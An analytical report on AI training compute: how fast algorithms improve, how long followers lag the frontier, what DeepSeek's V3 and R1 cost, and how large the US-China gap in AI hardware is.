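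The record-holders improve so much faster because models differ enormously in efficiency. Mertens and colleagues found that, even among models from the same developer and period, one at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th. With hundreds of models to choose from, the smallest run that reached a score will usually belong to an exceptional or specialised model. The fast rates are therefore suited to estimating how soon at least one developer can reproduce an old capability, but they are less informative about a developer trying to build a broadly capable model that competes with the leader's.

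If efficiency rose tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would have been about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Epoch AI doubts that changes in architecture alone could explain such a gain and suggests that much of it came from better training data, including text written by other models. A follower can use that text only once those models exist.

Prices offer a rough check. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of test performance had fallen five- to tenfold a year. After adjusting for competition and cheaper hardware, it attributed about threefold a year to better algorithms. These figures are for running models, so the saving in training may differ. Ho, writing for Epoch AI in February 2026, put his best guess for training, including post-training, at tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. There is good evidence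 for a rate of several-fold a year, but not for an exact figure.

### Some improvements need large training runs

These estimates mostly assume that a better method saves the same fraction of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started from the earlier estimate that language models became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to identify the inventions responsible.

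First they trained small models with and without particular improvements, which together made training about eight times as efficient. Adding published estimates for better data and other changes they had not tested still left the total gain under 100-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues then compared two architectures at several sizes. The LSTM was a common design for language models in the early 2010s, and the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, is now the design of nearly all leading ones. The LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. If the transformer's advantage kept growing at the same pace as models improved, switching to it would have cut the compute needed for the larger training runs of 2023 by a factor of about 350. They estimated a further factor of 3.7 from adopting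 Hoffmann's balance between parameters and data.

With smaller improvements included, the total gain was 3,360-fold for a training run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, but only about 20-fold for one of 10^16 FLOP. The same inventions therefore helped developers with a lot of compute far more than those with little.

The largest transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, and reaching the scale of 2023 meant extrapolating the LSTM results across about five orders of magnitude. *Algorithmic progress in language models* also tested whether new methods changed how steeply performance rises with scale, and found a negligible effect. But its data came from existing models, in which compute and methods improved together, so it could not separate the two as cleanly as a controlled experiment. Gundlach's result is plausible evidence that scale matters, but the figure of 3,360 could easily be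 wrong.

The history also does not prove that future improvements will favour large developers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because they expected training runs to grow. A developer that expects to stay short of chips has reason to look for methods that work well at a smaller scale.

### Cheaper training helps followers and leaders

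Pilz and colleagues describe two effects that follow from a simple model. Chips determine how many FLOP a developer gets for its money, and methods determine how much performance it gets from those FLOP. Chips and methods both improve over time, so existing capabilities get cheaper (the access effect) and a fixed budget buys more performance (the performance effect).

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the performance of AI chips per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year since 2023. Combined with the historical 2.7-fold annual improvement in methods, that makes each dollar about four times as effective every year. At that rate, if neither side increases its spending, a follower with a sixteenth of the leader's budget can train today's leading model after two years. But the leader's budget also becomes 16 times as effective over those two years, so the leader still has 16 times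 the follower's effective compute.

For this reason, Pilz and colleagues expect large developers to discover most new capabilities first, and smaller developers and eventually individuals to follow. If a capability is useful only above some level of performance, the leader may have no competitors until others cross that level.

The assumption of fixed budgets is unrealistic for the leading developers. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. A follower has to increase its compute just as fast to keep the ratio of the leaders' compute to its own from growing.

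### From a ratio to a lag

The delay follows from three quantities. Let R be the compute gap, counted in training compute. Let g be the yearly growth of the leader's effective compute, and L the lag in years. If the leader has effective compute E now and both sides use equally good methods, the follower has E/R. The leader had E/g^L at a time L years ago. The follower's model matches the leader's old one when these are equal:

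E/R = E/g^L

so g^L = R, and therefore

L = ln R / ln g

If training compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve 2.7-fold, effective compute grows about 13-fold a year. A fourfold compute gap then gives a lag of about 6.5 months, and a 16-fold gap about 13 months. The table also shows the lags if effective compute grows only fivefold a year, or if it grows 30-fold because methods improve sixfold while training compute still grows fivefold.

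| Compute gap R | Lag if g = 5 | Lag if g = 13 | Lag if g = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 3 months | 2 months |
| 4 | 10 months | 6.5 months | 5 months |
| 16 | 21 months | 13 months | 10 months |
| 100 | 34 months | 22 months | 16 months |

Better methods shorten the lag even though both sides have them. With a fifth of the leader's compute, the follower can do a training run as large as the leader's from a year ago. Because it uses this year's methods, its model is better than the leader's was then. At g = 13, the follower is about 7.5 months behind instead of 12.

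Because the formula is logarithmic, each doubling of the compute gap, R, adds the same delay, about three months when g is 13. The delay is therefore not very sensitive to errors in R. The earlier comparison of OpenAI with MiniMax gave a ratio of about 35 for research and development compute and 15 for final training runs. With g = 13, these ratios imply delays of about 17 and 13 months.

The value of g is also uncertain. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies yearly growth factors of 1.5, 2.5 and 3 and rounds the result down to tenfold, which would make the lag for a 16-fold gap about 14 months. MIRI's rates of 16-fold or 60-fold are not suitable values for g because they include what developers gain by learning from stronger models, and the leader has no stronger model to learn from.

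Test scores can be used to check the result without estimating algorithmic progress. On the scale that Ho and colleagues built, frontier capability rose by about 0.55 points a year. With their average k of 0.168, a 16-fold compute gap corresponds to 0.168 × ln 16, or 0.47 points, which is most of the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. At 0.55 points a year, the leader gains that much in about ten months. Using the k for Llama 2 instead gives 12 months, and using the k for Llama 3.1 gives seven. These estimates are close to the table's lags for faster growth, although they rely on Meta's models being representative of other developers' models.

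By the same calculation, slower progress makes the lag longer. Ho and colleagues found signs that frontier progress roughly doubled in speed in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 points a year. Their method often finds such changes where there are none, so the date and size are tentative. The leader would take 16 months to open a gap of 0.47 points at the slower speed and eight months at the faster one. If progress slowed, a country could therefore fall more months behind without its models becoming any worse relative to the leader's.

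### When the formula gives the wrong answer

Leaders and followers do not always have the same methods. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's architecture and data in 2019, but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues note that new techniques increasingly spread through leaks, researchers changing jobs, or independent discovery. If a leader's secret methods double the effect of its compute, the effective gap is 2R and the lag grows by about three months at g = 13. If the follower has better methods, the lag shrinks according to the same calculation.

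Access to hardware can affect who has the better methods. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* drew on some small tests and a review of past advances, and found that the largest improvements had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. A follower with few chips for experiments may miss such improvements or learn of them late. R would then understate its disadvantage.

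The formula also treats R as constant. If the leader's training compute grows fivefold a year and the follower's only 2.5-fold, the gap doubles every year. A follower that starts with a quarter of the leader's compute has a sixteenth two years later, and its lag rises from 6.5 months to 13. If the follower's compute grows faster than the leader's, the lag shrinks. Growth is also uneven. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5. In such years, a follower whose training runs keep growing can close much of the compute gap, although the leader may still be improving its data and post-training.

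Improvements that depend on scale are a more serious problem, because they undermine the idea of a single g. Gundlach and colleagues show that the rate of algorithmic progress depends on the baseline. Ever larger modern transformers appear to become 63% more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, but show a constant twofold advantage over earlier transformers. If frontier methods had stopped improving, a follower with a sixteenth of the compute could only match what the leader did when its training runs were a sixteenth of their present size. With training compute growing fivefold a year, the follower would be 21 months behind instead of 13. Epoch AI points out that capability improved over 2025 without much growth in training compute, so methods or data must still have been getting better.

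New methods may also work only for developers with enough compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case in which capability equals training compute T multiplied by the smaller of T and algorithm quality A. If A is 8, a leader with a T of 16 scores 16 × 8 = 128, and a follower with a T of 1 scores 1 × 1 = 1. The leader has 16 times the compute but 128 times the capability, although both have the same algorithms. Improving A to 16 would double the leader's score and leave the follower's unchanged. Nobody has shown that real methods depend this sharply on compute, but any tendency in this direction would make the true lag longer than the formula's.

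Finally, the calculation assumes that each side has only the models it trains from scratch. A follower that builds on an open-weight model, distils a stronger one or steals its parameters benefits from someone else's compute, so its lag can be much shorter than the one calculated from its own hardware.

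## What is the smallest programme that has come near the frontier?

The best-documented small programme to come near the frontier produced DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts R1's training compute at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of its speculative figure for OpenAI's o1, the model R1 most resembled. At ordinary rental prices, the chip time for R1's final training runs cost about $6 million, and the research behind them probably brought the total compute cost to tens of millions of dollars. Other organisations have had enough chips for a run of that size and still ended up far behind.

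### How large frontier runs have become

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates that about 30 public models had passed that mark by April 2025 and two had passed 10^26. The table combines estimates from both sources and compares each model with DeepSeek-V3, the base model for DeepSeek's R1.

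| Model | Release | Estimated training compute | Multiple of DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | over 10^25 FLOP | over 3 |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 15 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 12 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | over 10^26 FLOP | over 30 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 1.2 to 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP | 40 to 170 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 150 |

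The range for GPT-4.5 is calculated from Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At 10^15 FLOP per second per chip and 40% utilisation, the low estimates give 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and the high estimates give 5.7 × 10^26. The figure for GPT-4o is also uncertain, and Epoch AI gives a range of 1 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

As of September 2026, Grok 4 was still the largest training run for which Epoch AI had published an estimate. Frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six times. Epoch AI finds that training costs have risen more slowly, by about 3.5 times a year, because chips have become cheaper to use.

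However, the largest run has often not produced the best model. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the leading models used less than three times its training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes GPT-5's smaller run to reasoning training, which made it possible to get the same result with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In its illustration, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could match the result with $20 million of pre-training, without changing the post-training budget.

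OpenAI could have applied the new training to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments, more training problems and more time, and Anthropic was already ahead in coding. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI therefore pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model and released the result as GPT-5. Although the final run was smaller, OpenAI's total spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

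### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek released V3 in late December 2024. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The usual formula gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The report also gives the hardware, so anyone can check the answer. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, with the same peak speed but slower links between chips. Pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours, or about 54 days. At the H800's peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, the chips could have done 9.5 × 10^24 operations in that time, so they delivered about 35% of their peak. That falls within the normal range for large runs, and there is no sign in these numbers of a hidden larger cluster. (DeepSeek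 did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which the chip's peak is higher, so the true utilisation was lower.)

Llama 3 405B, which Meta had released five months earlier, took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly 12 times as much as V3. Meta trained it on only slightly more text, about 15.6 trillion tokens by the same formula. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, while V3 uses 37 billion, and this accounts for almost all of the difference in compute.

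Splitting a model into experts makes it harder to train on many chips. The experts sit on different machines, so the chips must constantly send tokens to one another, which the H800's slow links make especially difficult. DeepSeek wrote a training schedule in which the chips compute on one batch while they exchange data for another, which eliminated nearly all of the waiting. Using 8-bit numbers saved memory and time, and nobody had publicly shown before that this would work for so large a model. DeepSeek had already tested the basic architecture in V2, an earlier and smaller model.

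In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 was comparable to GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It scored 88.5% on MMLU and 59.1% on GPQA. It answered fewer factual questions correctly than either model in English, but more in Chinese, which suggests that its weaker English result reflects the choice of training text as much as a lack of scale.

### R1 and the $6 million

DeepSeek made R1 by training V3's pre-trained version with reinforcement learning, as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes. The model writes 16 answers to each question, and a program marks them. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and training makes the right ones more likely. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that question.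 A common older method needs a second large model to judge how promising each answer is. Comparing answers within a group avoids the computation that second model would require.

DeepSeek first used reinforcement learning alone, for 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, to produce R1-Zero. R1-Zero was far better at maths than the model it started from, but its answers were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For R1 itself, DeepSeek alternated reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, most of them correct answers from a partly trained version of the model.

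The two technical reports together give the bill, at DeepSeek's assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour.

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3 pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.33 million |
| Extending V3 to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.24 million |
| V3 post-training | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $0.20 million |
| Generating data for R1 | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| R1 | 41,000 | $0.08 million |
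| Total | 2,935,000 | $5.87 million |

Reasoning training therefore took about 5% of the chip time, though perhaps a larger share of the FLOP.

The V3 report states that its $5.576 million leaves out earlier research and the experiments on architecture, algorithms and data. The figure also leaves out salaries, and it prices the chips as though DeepSeek could rent 2,048 of them for only two months. Renting the same cluster for a year at $2 per chip-hour would cost $36 million. V3's post-training figure of 5,000 chip-hours is also incomplete. DeepSeek taught V3 to reason partly by distilling a model from the R1 series, and training that model would have taken far more than 5,000 chip-hours if it was anything like R1-Zero.

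Early commentary often left out these limits. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) repeated a claim that V3 had cost a fiftieth as much as comparable models. V3 used about a twelfth of the training compute of Llama 3 405B, and somewhere between a third and a fifteenth of GPT-4o's. A factor of fifty is hard to reach without comparing the cost of DeepSeek's final training run with a rival's wider spending.

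The same analysis described R1's performance as comparable to o1's, which was fair for mathematics. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME 2024 competition problems and 97.3% on MATH, an easier set. It trailed o1 on GPQA Diamond, with 71.5% against 77%. R1 came out four months after OpenAI released the first preview of o1. That is much shorter than the lag of about 11 months that the formula from the previous section gives for a tenfold compute gap, if effective compute grows 13-fold a year.

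The timing probably helped, because reasoning training was new and even the leaders had spent little compute on it. A follower could match their effort for a few hundred thousand dollars. Leading developers then increased that compute about tenfold every few months, so repeating R1's feat against the reasoning models of a year later would have cost much more in post-training. The $6 million figure dates from January 2025 and should not be read as the cost of coming near the frontier at any later time.

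### Chinese runs in 2026

The Chinese models of 2026 are much bigger. On 16 July, the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), from an independent newsletter, describes K3 as almost twice the size of DeepSeek V4 and by far the largest open-weight model. It preliminarily estimates that K3 is slightly more capable overall than OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, so K3 also counts as near the frontier.

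Neither model has a training-compute estimate as well founded as V3's, and total parameter count is a poor guide to compute. If Moonshot trained K3 on as many tokens as V3, training would have taken about 5 × 10^24 FLOP if K3 used 2% of its parameters for each token, or 1.4 × 10^25 if it used 5.5%, as V3 does. More training tokens would raise both figures. K3 probably took more compute than V3, perhaps several times more, but anything more exact would be a guess.

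The growth in size suggests that Chinese developers have not found V3's scale sufficient for staying close to the frontier. Like the leaders, they used efficient methods to build larger models rather than stopping at V3's 671 billion parameters.

### The cost of the whole programme

The estimate that final runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute rests on press reports of documents OpenAI showed to investors. For 2024, the reports list $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute. The $1 billion is one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the full research cost $2 billion and the total for research and development $5 billion. The final runs of released models cost about $500 million. If OpenAI had spread the research cost over four years, the total would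 be $7 billion and the final runs' share about 7%.

These numbers are unaudited. The documents date from September 2024 and include a forecast for the last quarter, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates "training" from "research". But the final runs would make up most of the total only if they were several times larger than Epoch AI thinks.

The stock-market filings of MiniMax and Z.ai are firmer evidence, because the companies published their own compute spending. Denain and Wu estimated what share of it went to final runs, which works out to about $32 million in a year for MiniMax and about $27 million for Z.ai. They assumed that chips ran at 15–35% of their peak in pre-training and lower in reinforcement learning, and that renting a chip cost $1.50 to $3 an hour. They also matched each year's spending with the models released one quarter later. Z.ai's total leaves out the hardware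 it owns, so its true share for final runs is probably lower than the estimated 12.3%.

No comparable filing from DeepSeek is available. If the $5.9 million for V3 and R1 was the same share of its research and development compute as final runs were at these three companies, the programme would have cost between $26 million and $61 million. This estimate is rough because the shares cover a year's worth of models and DeepSeek's share may be unusual. It is still a better guide to the cost of entry than $6 million, and it is lower than the $141 million and $216 million that two other Chinese followers reported.

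Salaries add to the cost. According to Epoch AI, a junior researcher at DeepSeek earns the equivalent of $100,000 to $200,000 a year. A hundred of them would cost $10–20 million a year, well above the price of the final training runs.

A follower can skip some of the leaders' experiments, but MiniMax and Z.ai still used most of their compute outside their final training runs. A follower that knows a method works must still find the settings that work on its own data and chips. Even with full instructions, it must complete a training run of perhaps three months while the leaders continue to improve.

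All of these programmes are tiny compared with the leaders. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI was using computing capacity equal to 1.7 million H100s and Anthropic 1.2 million, including research, training and serving customers. DeepSeek's 2,048 chips had about a thousandth of OpenAI's capacity. If OpenAI could have used all of its capacity for V3's pre-training, at 40% utilisation, the job would have taken less than an hour and a half. Nobody can train a model that way, but the comparison shows roughly how many experiments of V3's size such a company could run.

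### How much compute new methods need

The published record suggests that a developer short of chips could still invent new methods, even if research takes most of the money. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pre-training improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and adds up the compute used for the experiments in each original paper.

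Many of the 36 innovations needed very little compute. Training all the models in the paper that introduced the transformer took 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which a single H100 could now do in little more than a day. Nine of the innovations used a negligible number of operations, because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation and could be tested without a full training run. Some of those nine still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. ZeRO, which divides a model's training data structures among many chips, took almost no FLOP to test but required a cluster as fast as about 50 H100s.

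Barnett then asked which innovations would have been possible under a limit on compute. A cap at the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half of them, as would a cap at eight H100s. This estimate overstates the harm, because researchers under a cap would have run smaller experiments or run them for longer.

Much of the difference between this result and the $4.5 billion a year that one company spends on compute outside its final runs comes from work that papers leave out. Barnett counted only the experiments reported for ideas that succeeded, which excludes abandoned ideas, the earlier work each paper relied on, and much of the later testing at large scale. A developer preparing an expensive run has to pay for all of this, and must also check that a dozen innovations work together. Barnett's sample also excludes the secret methods of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic,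 and any work on post-training.

The compute used to develop each innovation has also been rising, by about 2.5-fold a year if the nine negligible cases are excluded. If that continues until 2028, the median innovation will take 10^24 FLOP, about a third of V3's pre-training compute, and a cluster of around 1,000 H100s. A programme of DeepSeek's size in 2024 could run only a few experiments on that scale. A small developer can still have good ideas, as DeepSeek did: 5 of the 17 innovations that Barnett traced in V3 were its own. But a shortage of chips makes it harder to find out which ideas work at scale.

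### Enough chips, but far behind

Many governments and companies could do a training run of 3 or 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and several have done one without approaching the frontier. In September 2023, the Technology Innovation Institute, a state-funded laboratory in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon 180B. It had trained all 180 billion parameters on 3.5 trillion tokens with up to 4,096 A100s, using 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than V3 used. Falcon scored about 70% on MMLU, while GPT-4 had scored 86% six months earlier.

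V3 scored 88.5% fifteen months later with less compute. Better public methods explain part of the improvement, since Falcon's developers could not use ideas from 2024. They also used most of the model's parameters on every token and trained it on relatively little text for its size. The amount was about right by the Chinchilla proportions, but V3 was trained on four times as much. Falcon's text was also mostly ordinary web pages, with only a few per cent computer code.

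In September 2025, two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, whose larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Training took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly twice V3's compute, on a public machine with thousands of Nvidia chips. In its developers' own comparison on general language tests, Apertus scored about the same as Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta had released more than a year earlier. The developers had other aims, so they published everything, covered over a thousand languages, and left out text whose owners had objected to its use in training. They also did not give Apertus the kind of reasoning training that had made R1 competitive eight months before.

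Mistral, a French commercial developer, has come closer. In December 2025 it released Mistral Large 3, which it trained on 3,000 H200s, a more capable cluster than DeepSeek's. The model has 675 billion parameters and uses 41 billion at a time, nearly the same as V3. But it came out a year after V3 and had no reasoning version at launch. By then, matching DeepSeek's old hardware and design was no longer enough to be near the frontier.

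In the United States, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's training compute without clearly beating the best models from other companies, according to Epoch AI. Meta's AI laboratory had the equivalent of about a million H100s at the end of 2025. Epoch AI also considers Grok 3 and Grok 4 inefficient for their size.

The weaker programmes lacked different things. Apertus had restrictions on its data, and Falcon had less useful data. Reasoning training also requires large collections of problems with checkable answers, and engineers who can run the model through them at scale. Having a supercomputer doesn't provide either. Good researchers are expensive too. Junior ones at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, which a university can rarely match.

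Users matter as well, because they supply training data and revenue. DeepSeek drew some of its post-training questions from users who had agreed to share their prompts. Customers also help pay for the next round of chips. OpenAI took in about $3.7 billion in 2024, although it spent more than that. A national research project usually has to ask its government for more money to train a successor.

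## How large is the hardware gap between the United States and China?

Published estimates of the American lead in AI hardware range from about sixfold to about fiftyfold. Some cover the chips that each country's companies make in a year, some cover training compute, and some cover every chip a country's companies can use. To add up different kinds of chip, analysts convert them into H100 equivalents by dividing each chip's rated processing power by that of Nvidia's H100.

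The highest figure for the gap appears in a late-2026 podcast script by 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that covers AI risk. Epoch AI compared Nvidia's 2026 output with that of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated a sixteenfold gap, which trade press articles such as ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reported. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) and Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) compare the two countries' totals.

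| What the estimate counts | US advantage | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| AI compute each country produces in a year | about 50x | 80,000 Hours, late 2026 |
| AI compute Nvidia and Huawei produce in 2026 | about 25x | Epoch AI, 2026 |
| Compute for training AI | about 16x | Institute for Progress, 2026, via ServerNews |
| Total compute capacity | about 10x | RAND, May 2025 |
| Compute installed in the US against all compute available to Chinese firms | 6x to 7x in 2027, before any tighter controls | Rhodium Group, December 2026 |

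### What each ratio counts

80,000 Hours does not show how it arrived at fifty. The number fits an earlier forecast by the Institute for Progress that China's chip output would be 1–2% of US production in 2026, which would make US production 50 to 100 times larger. "US production" here means chips that American companies design, including Nvidia's, which the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures.

Epoch AI's newer estimate implies a smaller gap. It expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100s, against 23 million H100 equivalents from Nvidia, a ratio of 26. But both countries have other chipmakers. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom shipped Google TPU chips equal to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than twice Huawei's expected output for the year. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council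 on Foreign Relations, estimated that Google's chips would add 34% to Nvidia's total for 2025, and that chips from the Chinese firm Cambricon would add 12% to Huawei's. Applying the same percentages to 2026 raises the ratio to about 31. A ratio of 50 therefore looks high, unless one discounts the Huawei chips that contain foreign parts.

The sixteenfold figure is harder to interpret, but it most likely compares the training compute of the leading laboratories on each side. ServerNews and Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, a market commentary dated 25 October, describe it as an advantage in capacity for training AI, while 80,000 Hours applies it to AI computing power in general. It cannot be a ratio of national totals. The Institute for Progress put China's whole supply at 4.6 million H100 equivalents, including rented chips, so the United States would need about 74 million. ChinaTalk's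 *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from April 2026, cites an estimate of 20 million for everything the leading chip designers had produced up to then. Even with all of Nvidia's 2026 output and several million from Google, the world total falls well short of 74 million. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports that Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a summit at Tsinghua University that American laboratories had ten to a hundred times the compute of Chinese ones, a range that includes the sixteenfold figure.

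Rhodium Group's ratio is lower because it compares all the computing power Chinese firms can use, in any country, with only the chips installed in the United States. This leaves out data centres that American companies run abroad. The figures are also projections for 2027 under two scenarios. In one, Washington lets Chinese firms rent computing power through American cloud companies, and the gap peaks at 7x. In the other, strict enforcement of chip controls widens the gap from 6x to 12x.

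Other estimates of national totals support a US total about five to seven times China's before any such tightening. ChinaTalk estimated in April that China had 2.8 million H100 equivalents, or 14% of the 20 million, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, or 9% to 24%. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* puts China at about 15% of the world's AI compute and all other countries outside the United States at 10%, which leaves 75% for the United States, five times China's share. RAND's tenfold figure predates much of the growth in the capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad.

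### Where China's compute comes from

According to the Institute for Progress, cited by The Economist in an article carried by Hindustan Times, nearly a quarter of China's supply comes from remote access, meaning rented time on chips in data centres that are often abroad. A further fifth comes from smuggled chips, and domestic chips and legal imports make up the rest. The table divides this remainder using Epoch AI's production figures, so its last two rows are much rougher than the first two.

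| Source | Share of supply | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Remote access | nearly a quarter | about 1 million |
| Smuggled chips | about a fifth | about 0.9 million |
| Domestic chips | perhaps a third | about 1.5 million |
| Legal imports | perhaps a quarter | about 1.2 million |

The domestic row starts from the 800,000 chips that Epoch AI thinks Huawei made in 2025. If all were Ascend 910Cs, rated at about three-quarters of an H100, they would equal 600,000 H100s. Huawei's 2026 output adds 880,000. The row leaves out older chips and those from other Chinese makers, but it includes chips made in the last weeks of 2026 that may not yet be in use.

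China's legal chip imports are large in number but add less compute than that number of top chips would. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reports that Nvidia legally delivered about one million chips to China in 2024, mostly H800s and H20s. The H20 has less than a sixth of the processing power of the H200, an improved version of the H100. Washington has allowed sales of the H200 since January 2026, but Beijing told its AI companies to delay buying it, according to 80,000 Hours. Chinese firms instead bought over a million of Nvidia's gaming and design cards that year for AI work.

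Estimates of smuggling are very uncertain. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 equivalents through 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 was about a third of China's compute at the time. If that estimate and the Institute for Progress's are both right, the amount of smuggled compute has grown since then, but its share of China's compute has fallen because China's total has more than doubled.

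The estimated share for remote access also depends on the model used. ChinaTalk put it at over a third in April 2026. In November, its *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* used a new model of Chinese compute and lowered the estimate to about a fifth. The article's figures imply a national total of five to six million H100 equivalents, somewhat above the Institute for Progress's 4.6 million.

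Rented chips matter more for frontier training than their one-fifth share suggests, because they sit in much larger clusters than most domestic chips. When ChinaTalk counted only clusters of more than 2,000 chips, the rented share rose to a third, or about 1.2 million H100 equivalents, roughly what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk also cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which found signs that four Chinese laboratories had used Nvidia's Blackwell chips for six leading models. The laboratories could only have rented or smuggled those chips. According to CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, the White House says that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on restricted American chips in Thailand. Heffernan reports that China's embassy has called the accusations against Moonshot unfounded. The rented shares predate the full effect of a US rule, issued in November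 2026, that restricts Chinese renting.

Even the chips counted as domestic are partly foreign-made. Heim writes in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* that Huawei used a proxy company to obtain about three million dies, the pieces of silicon that do a chip's calculations, from TSMC. Together they were equivalent to about a million H100s. Epoch AI cites a teardown of the 910C, Huawei's leading chip in 2025, that found TSMC dies and South Korean memory.

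### Lithography, yields and memory

A chip factory uses light to print circuits onto silicon wafers. The finest patterns need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML can make. The Dutch government has never let ASML export one to China, as Hindustan Times' *America must get serious about Chinese chip spying* notes. SMIC, the Chinese foundry that makes most of Huawei's chips, relies on an older generation of machines. To print finer lines with these, it has to expose a single layer several times, which slows production and adds chances for error. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips, called Rubin.

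SMIC also throws away more of what it makes. Blablová and Rahman cite reports that fewer than half of its advanced dies worked, against 90% at TSMC for a comparable process. If defects fall at random across a wafer, the share of working dies (the yield) is

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the die. Large dies therefore suffer most. Huawei's 910C used two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and its successor, the Ascend 950, uses two of about 400. Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of the larger dies would work. With the same density of defects, 58% of the smaller ones would, and each wafer would give 44% more working silicon. Epoch AI thinks this is probably why Huawei made the dies smaller, though it left each chip with less room for processing.

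SMIC can make more Ascend dies than Huawei can currently use. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, and calculated that 20,000 of those or fewer would be enough to make millions of Ascend dies. SMIC also has to make Huawei's phone processors, but high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the tighter limit on AI chip production in 2026.

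A processor can only calculate as fast as memory supplies it with data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) speeds up that supply by stacking memory dies and placing the stack beside the processor, with thousands of connections between them. South Korean companies dominate HBM production. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, has started making HBM3, a generation that the South Korean companies began shipping in 2022, but The Economist reports that only a fifth of CXMT's HBM3 output is usable. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's supply of usable HBM in 2026 at 73 times Huawei's.

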